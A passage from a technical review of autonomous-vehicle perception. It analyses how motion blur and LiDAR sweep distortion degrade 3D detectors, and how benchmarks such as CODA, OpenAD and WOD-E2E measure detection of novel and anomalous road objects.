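For an object that moves sideways across the view,

streak in pixels = focal length × sideways speed × exposure time / distance

A car crossing 20 m ahead of a camera at 15 m/s (54 km/h) moves 15 cm during a 10 ms exposure. With a focal length of 1,250 pixels, it leaves a streak of 1,250 × 0.15 / 20 = 9.4 pixels. The car itself covers 250 pixels if it is 4 m long. This focal length roughly fits the 5.5 mm lens and 1,600-pixel-wide sensor that Scale's *nuScenes by Motional* lists for the nuScenes cameras.

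Movement along the line of sight causes much less blur than movement across it. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives a formula for blur from movement in any direction, and penalizes blur when choosing which vehicles should share their camera images. If the same car approaches head-on at 15 m/s, a point on it that appears 200 pixels from the image centre leaves a streak of only about 1.5 pixels.

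Blur depends on an object's speed relative to the camera, so a car in the next lane that keeps pace with the recording car stays sharp. When the recording car turns, everything blurs by about the same amount regardless of distance. At 30 degrees a second, a 10 ms exposure produces a streak of 6.5 pixels.

Exposure time differs a great deal between datasets. KITTI's cameras had a maximum of 2 ms, according to the project's website, cvlibs, while Scale gives a maximum of 20 ms for nuScenes. With the same 1,250-pixel focal length for all cases, the streaks are:

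| Exposure | Car at 15 m/s, 20 m away | Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s, 10 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms (KITTI limit) | 1.9 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 10 ms | 9.4 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| 20 ms (nuScenes limit) | 18.8 pixels | 3.8 pixels |

A detector trained on KITTI learns from images with almost no motion blur. The nuScenes training images probably contain some, mostly in dark scenes, where the automatic exposure is likely to be longest.

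### Blurring the image

Dong and colleagues imitate fast driving by applying a zoom blur to the whole image. This kind of filter averages a picture with enlarged copies of itself, which leaves streaks pointing away from the centre (Albumentations, *ZoomBlur* documentation). That is the right pattern for the front camera of a car driving straight ahead. The README lists separate functions for front and rear cameras and for side cameras, where the streaks presumably run sideways.

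The strength of the blur is unclear. Dong and colleagues set the "zoom factor" to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the five severities, but if the copies were two to six times as large as the original, hardly anything in the picture would be recognisable. The README's example for blurring single objects uses values from 0.02 to 0.10, which would fit enlargements of 2 to 10%. Real driving produces similar enlargements, at least close to the car. At 30 m/s with a 20 ms exposure, an object 10 m ahead grows by about 6% while the shutter is open, while one 40 m ahead grows by only 1.5%.

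A zoom blur doesn't account for this effect of distance, since it smears near and far objects alike if they are equally far from the image centre. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) criticises uniform blur for the same reason and proposes a version in which distant things move less. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) describes a simulator that traces light rays at random instants within the exposure and averages them, so each object is blurred according to its own movement.

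The next table gives mAP on nuScenes-C under the image blur and under the moving-object distortion, which blurs only the image patches of labelled objects and also shifts their LiDAR points:

| Detector | Input | Clean | Image blur | Moving-object distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | camera | 23.86 | 10.19 | 10.36 |
| PGD | camera | 23.19 | 9.64 | 10.47 |
| DETR3D | camera | 34.71 | 11.06 | 16.63 |
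| BEVFormer | camera | 41.65 | 19.79 | 20.22 |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 27.69 | not tested | 19.38 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.28 | not tested | 44.30 |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.17 | 55.99 | 45.43 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.38 | 64.39 | 51.01 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.45 | 64.74 | 51.63 |

Under image blur, the camera-only detectors lose 52% to 68% of their scores, while fusion detectors lose 3% to 13% because their LiDAR input is unchanged. On nuScenes-N, Li, Liu and colleagues measured a drop from 29.8 to 9.34 for FCOS3D and from 31.7 to 8.19 for PGD. These drops make motion blur the second most damaging of their four object distortions, after scale.

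For three of the four camera-only detectors, blurring only the objects degrades detection nearly as much as blurring the whole image. If the two blurs are about equally strong, most of the loss comes from missing detail on the objects, and it matters less whether the nuScenes-N blur covered the whole image. The fourth detector, DETR3D, seems to depend on a sharp background as well.

In the README's example, the object blur's streak pattern depends on which camera took the picture, regardless of how the object was moving. A car crossing in front of the car carrying the camera should have sideways streaks, but the program gives it the zoom pattern. The program also blurs parked cars.

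### Cutting the object into slices

For LiDAR, the moving-object distortion divides an object's box into three parts. The first stays where it is, the second moves forward by half a set amount, and the third by the full amount. The amounts for the five severities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, presumably in metres, though no unit is given.

These are the KITTI-C scores before and after the distortion, averaged over the severities:

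| Detector | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 84.39 → 54.60 | 54.49 → 4.80 | 70.38 → 28.77 |
| SECOND | 81.59 → 52.69 | 51.14 → 3.57 | 66.74 → 21.54 |
| PointRCNN | 80.57 → 50.54 | 54.40 → 4.86 | 71.00 → 23.88 |
| PointPillars | 78.41 → 50.15 | 51.41 → 3.30 | 62.81 → 21.04 |

Fusion does not reliably help with motion blur, since the distortion changes both inputs. The fusion detector Focals Conv falls from 85.88 to 49.14 on cars, below all six LiDAR-only detectors.

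The loss for pedestrians is the most alarming result in the motion tests, and their small size explains part of it. If a pedestrian's box is 0.9 m long and the program cuts it across the direction of the shift, the person becomes three slices at the highest severity, each 30 cm thick, with 30 cm gaps between them. A car gets gaps of the same width, but its slices are more than a metre thick.

The scoring rule alone does not explain the result. A box drawn tightly around all three slices would be 1.5 m long and overlap the original label by 0.6, which still passes the threshold of 0.5 for pedestrians. PV-RCNN averaged 4.80 over five severities, so it scored at most 24 even at the mildest one, where the slices move by only 10 and 20 cm. Such a steep drop from a small shift is surprising and may mean that the program moves the points further than the description suggests.

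### How far things move during a LiDAR sweep

A spinning LiDAR typically takes about 100 ms for one turn, so it captures a scene somewhat like a camera with a slow rolling shutter, as *Real-Time Truly-Coupled Lidar-Inertial Motion Correction and Spatiotemporal Dynamic Object Detection* (2024) describes. But the laser passes over any one object in a small part of that time. It crosses an object that spans 10 degrees of the circle in 100 × 10/360 = 2.8 ms. At 15 m/s the object moves about 4 cm in that time, so its two ends are out of place by about 4 cm relative to each other, which is a fifth of the smallest tested shift.

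The mismatch is far worse for a pedestrian. A person 10 m away whose box is 0.9 m wide spans about 5 degrees, which the laser crosses in 1.4 ms. At walking speed, the person moves 2 mm in that time. They would have to move at more than 400 m/s to shift by 60 cm.

Larger shifts occur within a single sweep in two situations. The first is when a car passes close by. A 4 m car passing only 3 m to the side spans 67 degrees, so at 15 m/s it moves 28 cm while the laser scans across it. The second is when a car is where the sweep begins and ends. *SMORE* (Chodosh, Madan et al., 2024) shows a passing car that the laser caught at both the start and the end of a turn, so the driver's window appears twice in different places. With 100 ms between the two measurements, a car at 15 m/s would move 1.5 m. Several LiDARs on one vehicle complicate the problem, because manufacturers often set them to point in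 different directions at any given moment to reduce interference.

Detectors for nuScenes usually merge several sweeps to obtain a denser point cloud, and this produces much bigger displacements. The README's example loads nine earlier sweeps in addition to the current one. At 20 sweeps a second, the oldest points are 0.45 s old. According to Chodosh and colleagues, the popular datasets correct the points for the recording car's movement, but essentially none of them corrects for the movement of other objects. The resulting trails are long:

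| | Within one 100 ms sweep | Across ten merged nuScenes sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 15 m/s, 20 m away | about 4 cm | 6.75 m |
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s, 10 m away | about 2 mm | 68 cm |

Shifts of 20 to 60 cm are realistic for a pedestrian in merged data. They look different from the tested shifts because each sweep adds another nearly intact copy of the person a few centimetres further on, whereas the distortion pulls a single copy apart. The training data for detectors that use merged sweeps also contains such trails throughout, usually with a number on each point that records its age, so the detectors' clean scores already include any harm the trails do.

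The pedestrian scores come from KITTI-C, whose detectors normally work on single sweeps. The drop to 4.80 shows that these detectors depend on a person's points forming one compact cluster. It is not evidence that LiDAR detectors miss people who walk, because a walking person is practically undistorted in a single sweep. For nuScenes-C, Dong and colleagues report only averages over ten classes, so their results do not show how well detectors find pedestrians there. The README's example also applies the distortions after merging the sweeps. For a fast car, many of the older points then lie outside the current box, and the program does not move them.

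Errors in correcting for the recording car's own movement can lower detection scores even more. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues add small random errors to the car's estimated position and heading. CenterPoint falls from 59.28 to 11.02 on nuScenes-C, and TransFusion falls from 66.38 to 9.01. A heading error of 0.02 radians, about one degree, displaces a point 30 m away by 60 cm. Dong and colleagues conclude that motion is the most harmful of their five categories, but much of that harm on nuScenes-C comes from this test of localization error.

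### Robo3D's "motion blur"

In *Robo3D* (2023), Kong, Liu and colleagues use "motion blur" in yet another sense. They add a random offset, drawn from a bell curve, to each coordinate of every LiDAR point in the scene. The curve's standard deviation rises over three severities from 0.04 to 0.10 for KITTI and from 0.20 to 0.40 for nuScenes, presumably in metres.

They intend this to imitate a LiDAR on a car that drives over bumps or makes a U-turn. But such movements shift neighbouring points together, whereas the test offsets each point independently, which makes every surface rough. In their own illustration, a scan of a square room from a moving sensor, the walls are skewed but still smooth. Dong and colleagues use nearly the same test, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.10 m, but call it Gaussian noise and count it as a sensor fault. Confusingly, both groups call their altered datasets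 KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

Kong and colleagues found that detectors tolerate this jitter better than segmentation models, which must classify every displaced point. Segmentation models tolerated it better when they used larger voxels, which average out small displacements. Detectors trained on the denser scans of KITTI and Waymo were more sensitive to jitter than those trained on nuScenes. These results concern noisy range measurements and have little bearing on moving objects.

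### Evidence from real blur

Measurements on naturally blurred images are scarcer. *LOVON* (2025) describes a legged robot that searches for objects with a YOLO detector. While the robot ran, camera shake blurred the images, and the detector missed the target in many frames where it was in view. This confirms that real blur can hide an object from a detector, but a running robot shakes far more than a car, so the result does not show how often this happens on a road.

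Comparing day and night driving does not isolate the effect of motion blur, although exposures are longer in the dark. On real nuScenes scenes, Dong and colleagues report that FCOS3D's mAP falls from 24.15 by day to 12.13 by night. But CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, also falls, from 56.69 to 30.98. The night scenes must therefore be harder for reasons besides blur, and the share of FCOS3D's drop due to blur is unknown. A cleaner test would be to run the same detector on images from two cameras mounted side by side, one with a short exposure and one with a long one.

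### Shorter exposures and event cameras

The simplest way to reduce motion blur is to shorten the exposure. For the crossing car in the first example, an exposure of about 1 ms keeps the streak to a single pixel, but it admits only a twentieth of the light of a 20 ms exposure. As *DiffPhysCam* explains, a photographer can compensate by raising the sensor's sensitivity, which adds noise, or by opening the aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus. Noise may be the worse problem for a detector. On nuScenes-C, FCOS3D scores 3.96 under Gaussian image noise and 10.19 under blur, though nobody has matched the strengths of the two distortions.

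An event camera has no exposure time. Each pixel records a change in brightness as soon as it happens, so fast movement produces more data instead of a smear. *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow* (2025) uses a downward-facing event camera to measure a vehicle's speed. An ordinary camera 60 cm above the road would need exposures of at most 0.17 ms at 40 m/s to keep the blur below 1% of the image. Event cameras have less of an advantage for detecting traffic, because objects many metres away cross the image far more slowly than the road just below the car.

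### Working with blurred data

Software can also discard blurred frames. *LOVON* measures how many sharp edges a frame has, replaces frames below a threshold with the last sharp one, and smooths the detector's confidence over time. This raised the share of usable frames by about 25%. On a road, the replacement would be out of date, because a car at 15 m/s moves 1.25 m between frames at the nuScenes rate of 12 images a second. The filter would also rarely catch a frame in which only one car is blurred.

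Deblurring tries to restore the sharp image. In *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, Sayed and Brostow (2020) compared five kinds of remedy for blur from a moving camera and found that deblurring first only partly improved detection. Changing the training labels to account for the uncertain outline of a blurred object helped more. Newer methods handle moving objects and a moving camera together. *MoBGS* (2025) reconstructs a sharp, changing 3D scene from blurry video, but its results depend on a good estimate of the exposure time. If the estimate is too long, artefacts appear on the moving objects, which a driving system most needs to detect correctly.

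*Image as an IMU* (2025) uses the motion blur in a single image to estimate how the camera moved during the exposure. It does this 30 times a second, without deblurring the image. The same geometry could in principle give the speed of a crossing car at a known distance, but not whether the car was moving left or right, because the streak looks the same either way.

Correcting motion distortion in LiDAR means moving each point to where the object was at one common moment. Chodosh and colleagues do this by assuming that each object keeps a constant velocity between sweeps, and their reconstructions of street scenes are about ten times as accurate as earlier ones. *Lidar with Velocity* (2021) estimates the velocity from the camera and LiDAR together and also corrects merged KITTI sweeps. Both methods require identifying the object's points first. A detector could get this information from earlier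 frames, unless the object, such as a cyclist, has only just come into view.

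## Novel objects

Scale, shear, rotation and motion blur all alter objects for which the detector has a class. A novel object is of a kind for which it has none, so even a perfect view leaves the detector without a right answer. An anomalous object is one that does not belong where it is, or is in an abnormal state. An object can be either, both or neither, as these examples show for a detector trained on the ten nuScenes classes:

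| Object | Novel | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of delivery robot on a crossing | yes | no |
| A sofa in the lane | yes | yes, it is out of place |
| An overturned lorry | no | yes, its state is abnormal |
| A parked bus | no | no |

An object is novel to a detector that was not trained on its class. A bus, for example, is novel to a detector trained only on KITTI's three classes (car, pedestrian and cyclist). Whether an object is anomalous depends on the scene. A sofa strapped to a removal van is not out of place, but it is still novel to a detector with no sofa class.

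Researchers use both words loosely. Li, Liu and colleagues illustrate them with photographs but define neither. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "novel classes" from "novel instances of common classes", and an overturned lorry would be a novel instance. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "corner case" for both tangled wires on the ground and a bicycle hanging from the back of a car.

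### What a closed-set detector does with a novel object

Faster R-CNN, a widely used image detector, works in four steps:

1. A first network proposes up to about a thousand boxes that might contain an object.
2. A second network gives each box a raw score for every class and one for background.
3. A softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The detector outputs the boxes whose best class exceeds a confidence threshold.

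Suppose a detector gives a delivery robot raw scores of 1 for car, 2 for pedestrian, 0.5 for cyclist and 2.5 for background. The softmax turns these into 11%, 31%, 7% and 51%. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the detector outputs nothing, because no object class reaches it. With a threshold of 30%, it reports a pedestrian with 31% confidence. If the robot were more upright and its pedestrian score rose from 2 to 4, the detector would report a pedestrian with 77% confidence.

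A detector can treat a novel object as background, label it as the nearest known class, or give its box such low confidence that the rest of the system ignores it. Training favours the first outcome because unlabelled objects in the training images usually count as background. Some detectors, such as RetinaNet, score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once, but their training doesn't guarantee low scores for an object they have never seen.

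### CODA

CODA was an early attempt to measure these failures on real roads. Li, Chen and colleagues included an object if it was novel in one of their two senses and blocked, or was about to block, a possible path of the car. They treated the six classes of SODA10M, a Chinese driving dataset, as common: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

Most of the scenes come from ONCE, a collection of a million scenes from Chinese cities. To avoid looking through all of them by hand, the researchers wrote a program that searches for candidates:

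1. It removes the LiDAR points at ground level and groups the rest into clusters. Two neighbouring points belong to the same object if the angle between the longer laser beam and the line joining the points is above a threshold, here 8 degrees. For two beams 0.2 degrees apart that hit something at 20 m and 20.1 m, the angle is about 35 degrees, so the points go together. If the second beam travels 22 m, the angle is only 2 degrees, and the program separates them.
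2. It draws a box around each cluster in the camera image and discards boxes that mostly cover buildings, vegetation or other background.
3. It discards boxes that overlap with an ordinary object found by a detector trained on millions of similar scenes.

About 10% of the scenes were left, and human annotators kept 1,057 of them. CODA also includes 309 scenes from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes, whose labels already included some uncommon objects. In total, it has 1,500 scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects belong to novel classes, and the rest are unusual instances of common classes.

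Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and other traffic equipment, which are less exotic than the dog and the pushchair that Li, Chen and colleagues give as examples. Detectors trained on nuScenes have classes for cones and barriers.

Li, Chen and colleagues report average recall, or recall averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They avoid average precision because CODA labels only unusual objects, so a correctly detected ordinary car would count as a false positive. When they score all objects together, they ignore class names, so a dog reported as a pedestrian counts as found.

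| Detector | Trained on | Recall on that dataset | All CODA objects | Common classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 40.7 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | no such classes |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | no such classes |
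| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

The best result, 12.8%, is an average recall over strict overlap thresholds. At an overlap of 0.5, the same detector finds 23.2% of the objects. The selection also makes CODA harder, because step 3 keeps the objects that a strong detector missed. Only the scenes from ONCE were selected this way, and the same detector's average recall on them is 10.2%.

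Results for the RetinaNet trained on SODA10M give some idea of how often each kind of failure occurs. At an overlap of 0.5, it finds 25.2% of all CODA objects. It can label only the six common classes, and fewer than 10% of the objects belong to those, so at least 15 of the 25 percentage points must be novel objects that it found but mislabelled. For the other 75% of objects, it produced no box that fitted well enough. Many of its successful boxes probably had low confidence. It outputs 86 boxes per image on average, and if only the ten most confident count, its average recall falls from 11.9% to 5.4%. This drop somewhat overstates the effect of low confidence, because ordinary traffic takes up some of those ten places.

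ORE was the leading "open-world" detector at the time, one that can label an object "unknown". It calculates an "energy" from the class scores and compares it with the typical energies of known and unknown objects, which it learns from extra labelled data. According to the appendix, Li, Chen and colleagues took this data from CODA itself as well as SODA10M, which should have given ORE an advantage. Even so, its average recall for novel objects was only 3.4%.

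### CODA-LM: asking models to describe the scene

CODA later grew to about 10,000 scenes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, used 9,768 of them for CODA-LM, which tests models that take an image and answer in text. It has three tasks: describe everything in the scene that matters for driving, describe the object inside a red rectangle, and recommend what the driver should do. GPT-4V drafted the reference answers and people corrected them. A text-only GPT-4 then graded each model's answers, with people checking the grades. These are the scores out of 100 on 500 test scenes:

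| Model | Whole scene | Marked object | Driving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| LLaVA1.5-13B | 24.5 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

CODA-VLM is the researchers' own model, trained on the other CODA-LM scenes. GPT-4V may have benefited from having drafted the reference answers.

The marked-object task is the most relevant to novel objects, but it tests only naming, because the rectangle already shows where the object is. In one example, GPT-4V called a bollard a traffic cone. A car should avoid both, but a cone might mean roadworks ahead, while a bollard is a permanent and much harder obstacle. When GPT-4V received the box as coordinates instead of a drawn rectangle, its score fell from 56.3 to 12.9. So it could often describe an object it was shown, but it was poor at linking a description to a position, which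 a car must do to steer.

All of these models are old by the standards of 2026, and their scores say little about current ones.

### Detection without a fixed list of classes

One way to find novel objects is to use a class-agnostic detector, which learns only to separate objects from background. The first stage of Faster R-CNN does this, so Li, Chen and colleagues tested it separately on CODA. Trained on BDD100K, it reached an average recall of 10.6%, no better than the full detector and below RetinaNet's 12.8%, although it outputs far more boxes. It had learned what objects look like from cars and pedestrians, and this apparently transferred poorly to other objects.

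An open-vocabulary detector still needs a list of names, but the user can change the list without retraining the detector. A text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the detector does the same for each region of the image. Training on many captioned images makes the vectors for matching text and images similar, so the detector can assign a region the name with the most similar vector. If someone adds "mattress" to the list, the detector can look for mattresses even though no driving dataset labels them. Someone still has to think of adding that name, whereas open-ended detectors generate a name for each region themselves.

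OpenAD compares these approaches in 3D. Xia and colleagues used a multimodal language model to search KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo, ONCE and Argoverse 2 for scenes with unusual objects, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 2,000 scenes with 6,597 newly labelled unusual objects and 13,164 ordinary ones, in 206 classes. CODA's program had searched LiDAR clusters, but Xia and colleagues searched the images because LiDAR alone cannot pick out a cable or nails lying on the road.

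OpenAD matches predictions to objects by both position, using the nuScenes distance rule, and name, using the similarity of text encodings, so a synonym can still match. The next table shows average recall on the nuScenes scenes for classes that appear in the nuScenes training data and classes that do not. All the detectors learned to predict 3D boxes by training on nuScenes.

| Detector | Type | Input | Known classes | Novel classes |
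|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer v2 | closed-set | camera | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint | closed-set | LiDAR | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion | closed-set | both | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Find n' Propagate | open-vocabulary | LiDAR | 18.5 | 10.8 |
| OpenAD-Y | open-vocabulary | camera | 14.6 | 7.2 |
| OpenAD-Y | open-vocabulary | both | 30.0 | 12.7 |
| OpenAD-Y with BEVFusion | combined | both | 62.7 | 12.1 |

Closed-set detectors that score zero here may still locate some novel objects, because a detection counts only if its label closely matches the object's name. A detector that draws a perfect box around a delivery robot but labels it a pedestrian scores zero, whereas CODA's overall recall would count the same box as a success. The two benchmarks therefore measure different failures, and their scores are not interchangeable.

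OpenAD-Y converts boxes from YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary image detector, into 3D boxes by estimating their depth. Adding LiDAR to the camera raises its recall of novel classes from 7.2 to 12.7, presumably because the laser measures an object's distance regardless of its class.

Open-vocabulary detectors also produce more false detections. They tend to report irrelevant things, such as the sky, or draw several boxes around parts of one object. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend running both types of detector together and removing duplicates. The combination keeps nearly all of the open-vocabulary detector's recall on novel classes and slightly exceeds BEVFusion on known classes. But with a score of 12.1, it still misses or misnames most novel objects.

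### Driving models that skip the boxes

End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into a planned path. They do not need a list of object classes, so in principle they treat a novel object like any other. But they can only learn from the situations in their training data, where novel objects are rare.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of Waymo recordings chosen for their rarity. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then rejected about 70% of those, which left 0.03% of the total. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories. One category, foreign object debris, covers animals, large boxes, broken glass and flooded roads, and another covers special vehicles such as ambulances.

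Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary measures based on boxes fail here. Nobody can easily draw a box around a flock of birds or calculate the time until the car hits it. They instead had people rate three possible paths for each critical moment from 0 to 10. A model's planned path receives

rating of the human-rated path × 0.1^(excess)

where the excess is how far the plan goes beyond a permitted distance, as a fraction of that distance. At higher speeds the plan may be up to 1 m to the side after 3 seconds and 1.8 m after 5 seconds, with four times as much room forwards and backwards. A plan that is 1.2 m to the side of a path rated 10 after 3 seconds has an excess of 0.2 and gets 6.3. If it is within the limit after 5 seconds, it gets 10 there, and the average is about 8.2. The benchmark uses the best match among the three rated paths and never gives less than 4.

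Poutine, the best model that Xu and colleagues list, scored 7.99 in 2025. The best published result in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) is 8.14, just ahead of DriveMA-4B at 8.08. *NativeDrive* (2026) reaches 7.86 without reinforcement learning. The scale is compressed, so these differences are larger than they look. On a separate test set, adding rare scenarios to a model's training, using more cameras and sampling repeatedly together raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.39.

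A high score does not guarantee a safe plan, though. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) shows plans with a perfect 10 that fail to yield to a cyclist or head for the edge of the road. The overall score also averages all 11 categories, only one of which is devoted to foreign objects, so it does not measure how well a model avoids an object such as a sofa.

Editing a hazard into an otherwise unchanged scene gives a more direct test. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes 3,181 such edits to nuScenes scenes, adding hazards such as blocked lanes and collapsed road surfaces, and compares the plans of seven planners before and after each edit. The planned paths entered the hazard region in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. The plans changed by 1.3 to 2.2 m on average, but usually not enough to avoid the hazard. Planners with language models had no clear advantage,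 and ST-P3, a 2022 planner without one, had the lowest rate. Some of the hazards are familiar road users in dangerous positions, so the result is not specific to novel objects. The test also doesn't let planners replan as the car gets closer, as a real car would.

*OpenLongTail* (2026) tests driving models in a simulator, where the car can react as events unfold. In events with uncommon vehicles, NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 collided in 50% of runs and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in 33%. The difference between the two models may be due to chance, because the samples seem to be very small. The overall collision rates of 58.8% and 61.1% would fit 10 collisions in 17 runs and 11 in 18.

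General-purpose models can often tell that something is wrong without understanding what. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of crashes and other rare events. GPT-5 flagged 97.8% of the clips as unusual or dangerous but correctly explained only 46.5%. Every clip contained an unusual event, so the first figure doesn't measure false alarms. When asked only to describe the clip, with no hint of danger, GPT-5 correctly mentioned the event in 31.2%. Models specialised in driving did no better overall. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those tested, and most of the clips show unusual events rather than unfamiliar objects.

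A correct description of a novel object may not help if the model's driving does not match it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports this problem in its title.

### Does a car need to know what the object is?

Li, Chen and colleagues consider it more important to detect an obstacle than to identify its class. Results from their search program support this view. On the KITTI part of CODA, which they had selected without the program, it found 44.9% of large unusual objects at an overlap of 0.5, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN. The program finds clusters of points that stand above the road and removes those it recognises, so it can find a caravan or a pushchair without having a class for either.

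Distance also favours detecting first and naming later. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use a standard formula for stopping distance in metres:

speed × reaction time / 3.6 + speed² / (250 × friction)

with speed in km/h. At 100 km/h on dry asphalt, with a reaction time of 1 second and a friction coefficient of 0.75, a car needs about 81 m. At that range an unfamiliar object may be only a few dozen pixels wide. If the system waits until it can name the object, it may be too late to stop.

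Xia and colleagues disagree, arguing that a car needs an accurate description to know whether it can safely hit an object, whether the object might suddenly move, and whether it marks an area as closed. A plastic bag and a lump of concrete can have the same outline, but emergency braking for the bag on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. A car should leave more room for a dog than for a cardboard box of the same size, because the dog may run. Vassilev and colleagues likewise warn that mistaking a pedestrian for a stationary object can lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Some hazards, such as open manholes, are not solid objects, so an obstacle detector has nothing to detect.

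These arguments show that a car needs to know more about an object than that it is there, but not that it needs the object's name. Xia and colleagues' questions all concern properties, such as hardness or the ability to move, which a car could estimate for a robot it has never seen. The exact name is useful mainly because the car can infer such properties from it. Luo and colleagues also point out that a car may need to stop for, yield to or drive around the same vehicle, depending on where that vehicle stands, while hazards that look different can require the same response.

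The most defensible design is to treat any unexplained obstacle as solid and possibly moving, slow down early, and drop this caution only on good evidence that the obstacle is harmless. How well this works depends on the false alarm rate, because a car that brakes for every plastic bag is itself a hazard. CODA cannot measure that rate, since recall does not penalise extra boxes. OpenAD's precision penalises extra boxes, but it also counts a correctly located object with the wrong name as an error.

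## Anomalous objects

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) opens with accident figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. Most tests for such objects use anomaly segmentation instead of bounding boxes. The model gives each pixel of an image, or each point of a LiDAR scan, a score for how unlikely that pixel or point is to belong to any class the model was trained on.

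### What the benchmarks count as an anomaly

Most image benchmarks count a pixel as anomalous if its object belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning and closer to what the previous section called a novel object. "Truck" is one of the 19 classes, so an overturned truck counts as normal, and a model that flags it loses points for a false alarm. Nekrasov and colleagues explicitly exclude collisions and unexpected driver behaviour.

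Anomaly segmentation mostly tests unfamiliar categories. A fallen tree doesn't count as an anomaly, because "vegetation" is a known class. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) lists other ways an object can be abnormal, including its position, movement, condition and appearance. A high anomaly segmentation score is therefore no evidence that a model can detect when a familiar vehicle is in an abnormal state.

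### Scoring a single pixel

A segmentation network gives each pixel a raw score for every class, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The simplest anomaly score is based on the maximum softmax probability:

anomaly score = 1 − largest class probability

The softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so it ignores how strong the evidence was overall. Energy keeps that information:

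energy = −log(sum of exp(raw score) over all classes)

A higher energy means a more anomalous pixel.

The "rejected by all" score of Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, needs a network that divides the image into regions, or masks. Each mask has a probability for every class, and each pixel has a degree of membership in every mask. Multiplying the two and adding up over the masks gives the pixel one vote L per class. The score is then

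RbA = −[tanh(L₁) + tanh(L₂) + … + tanh(L_K)]

where K is the number of classes and tanh keeps each term below 1. If no class claims the pixel, the score is close to its maximum of zero.

Here are all three scores for made-up pixels in a network with the classes road, pavement and car:

| | On the road | On the edge between road and pavement | On a mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 10, 4, 3 | 7, 7, 0 | 3, −3, −4 |
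| 1 − largest probability | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Energy | −10.0 | −7.7 | −3.0 |
| Mask votes | 0.95, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
| RbA | −0.77 | −0.92 | −0.10 |

For the mattress, the exponentials of the raw scores are 20.09, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 20.15. The probability of road is 20.09 / 20.15 = 0.997, so the softmax score is 0.003, the same as for the real road. The energy is −log(20.15) = −3.0, far above the road's −10.0.

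The edge pixel's two likely classes split the probability, so the softmax score wrongly rates it as far more anomalous than the mattress. RbA adds the two classes' moderate scores and rates the pixel as normal. None of the scores detects an unusual object when the network confidently assigns it to a known class, for example when it gives a chair a high raw score for "car".

### Average precision and false alarms

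Pixel-level average precision (AP) works as it does for boxes, except that the evaluator ranks individual pixels by anomaly score. Random guessing gives an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) evaluates that ranking at a single threshold. The evaluator lowers the threshold until 95% of the anomalous pixels score above it, then calculates the share of normal pixels that also score above it.

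Even a small false positive rate matters because nearly all the pixels in a driving image are normal. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and a cardboard box might cover 2,400 of them. At an FPR95 of 5%, the model marks 95% of the box (2,280 pixels) as anomalous, along with about 105,000 normal pixels, so only 2% of the marked pixels are correct. At 0.1%, it still marks about 2,100 normal pixels, nearly as many as it marks on the box.

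Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. It can hide this problem. On one of the test sets below, the maximum softmax score has an AUROC of 87 but an AP of only 6.

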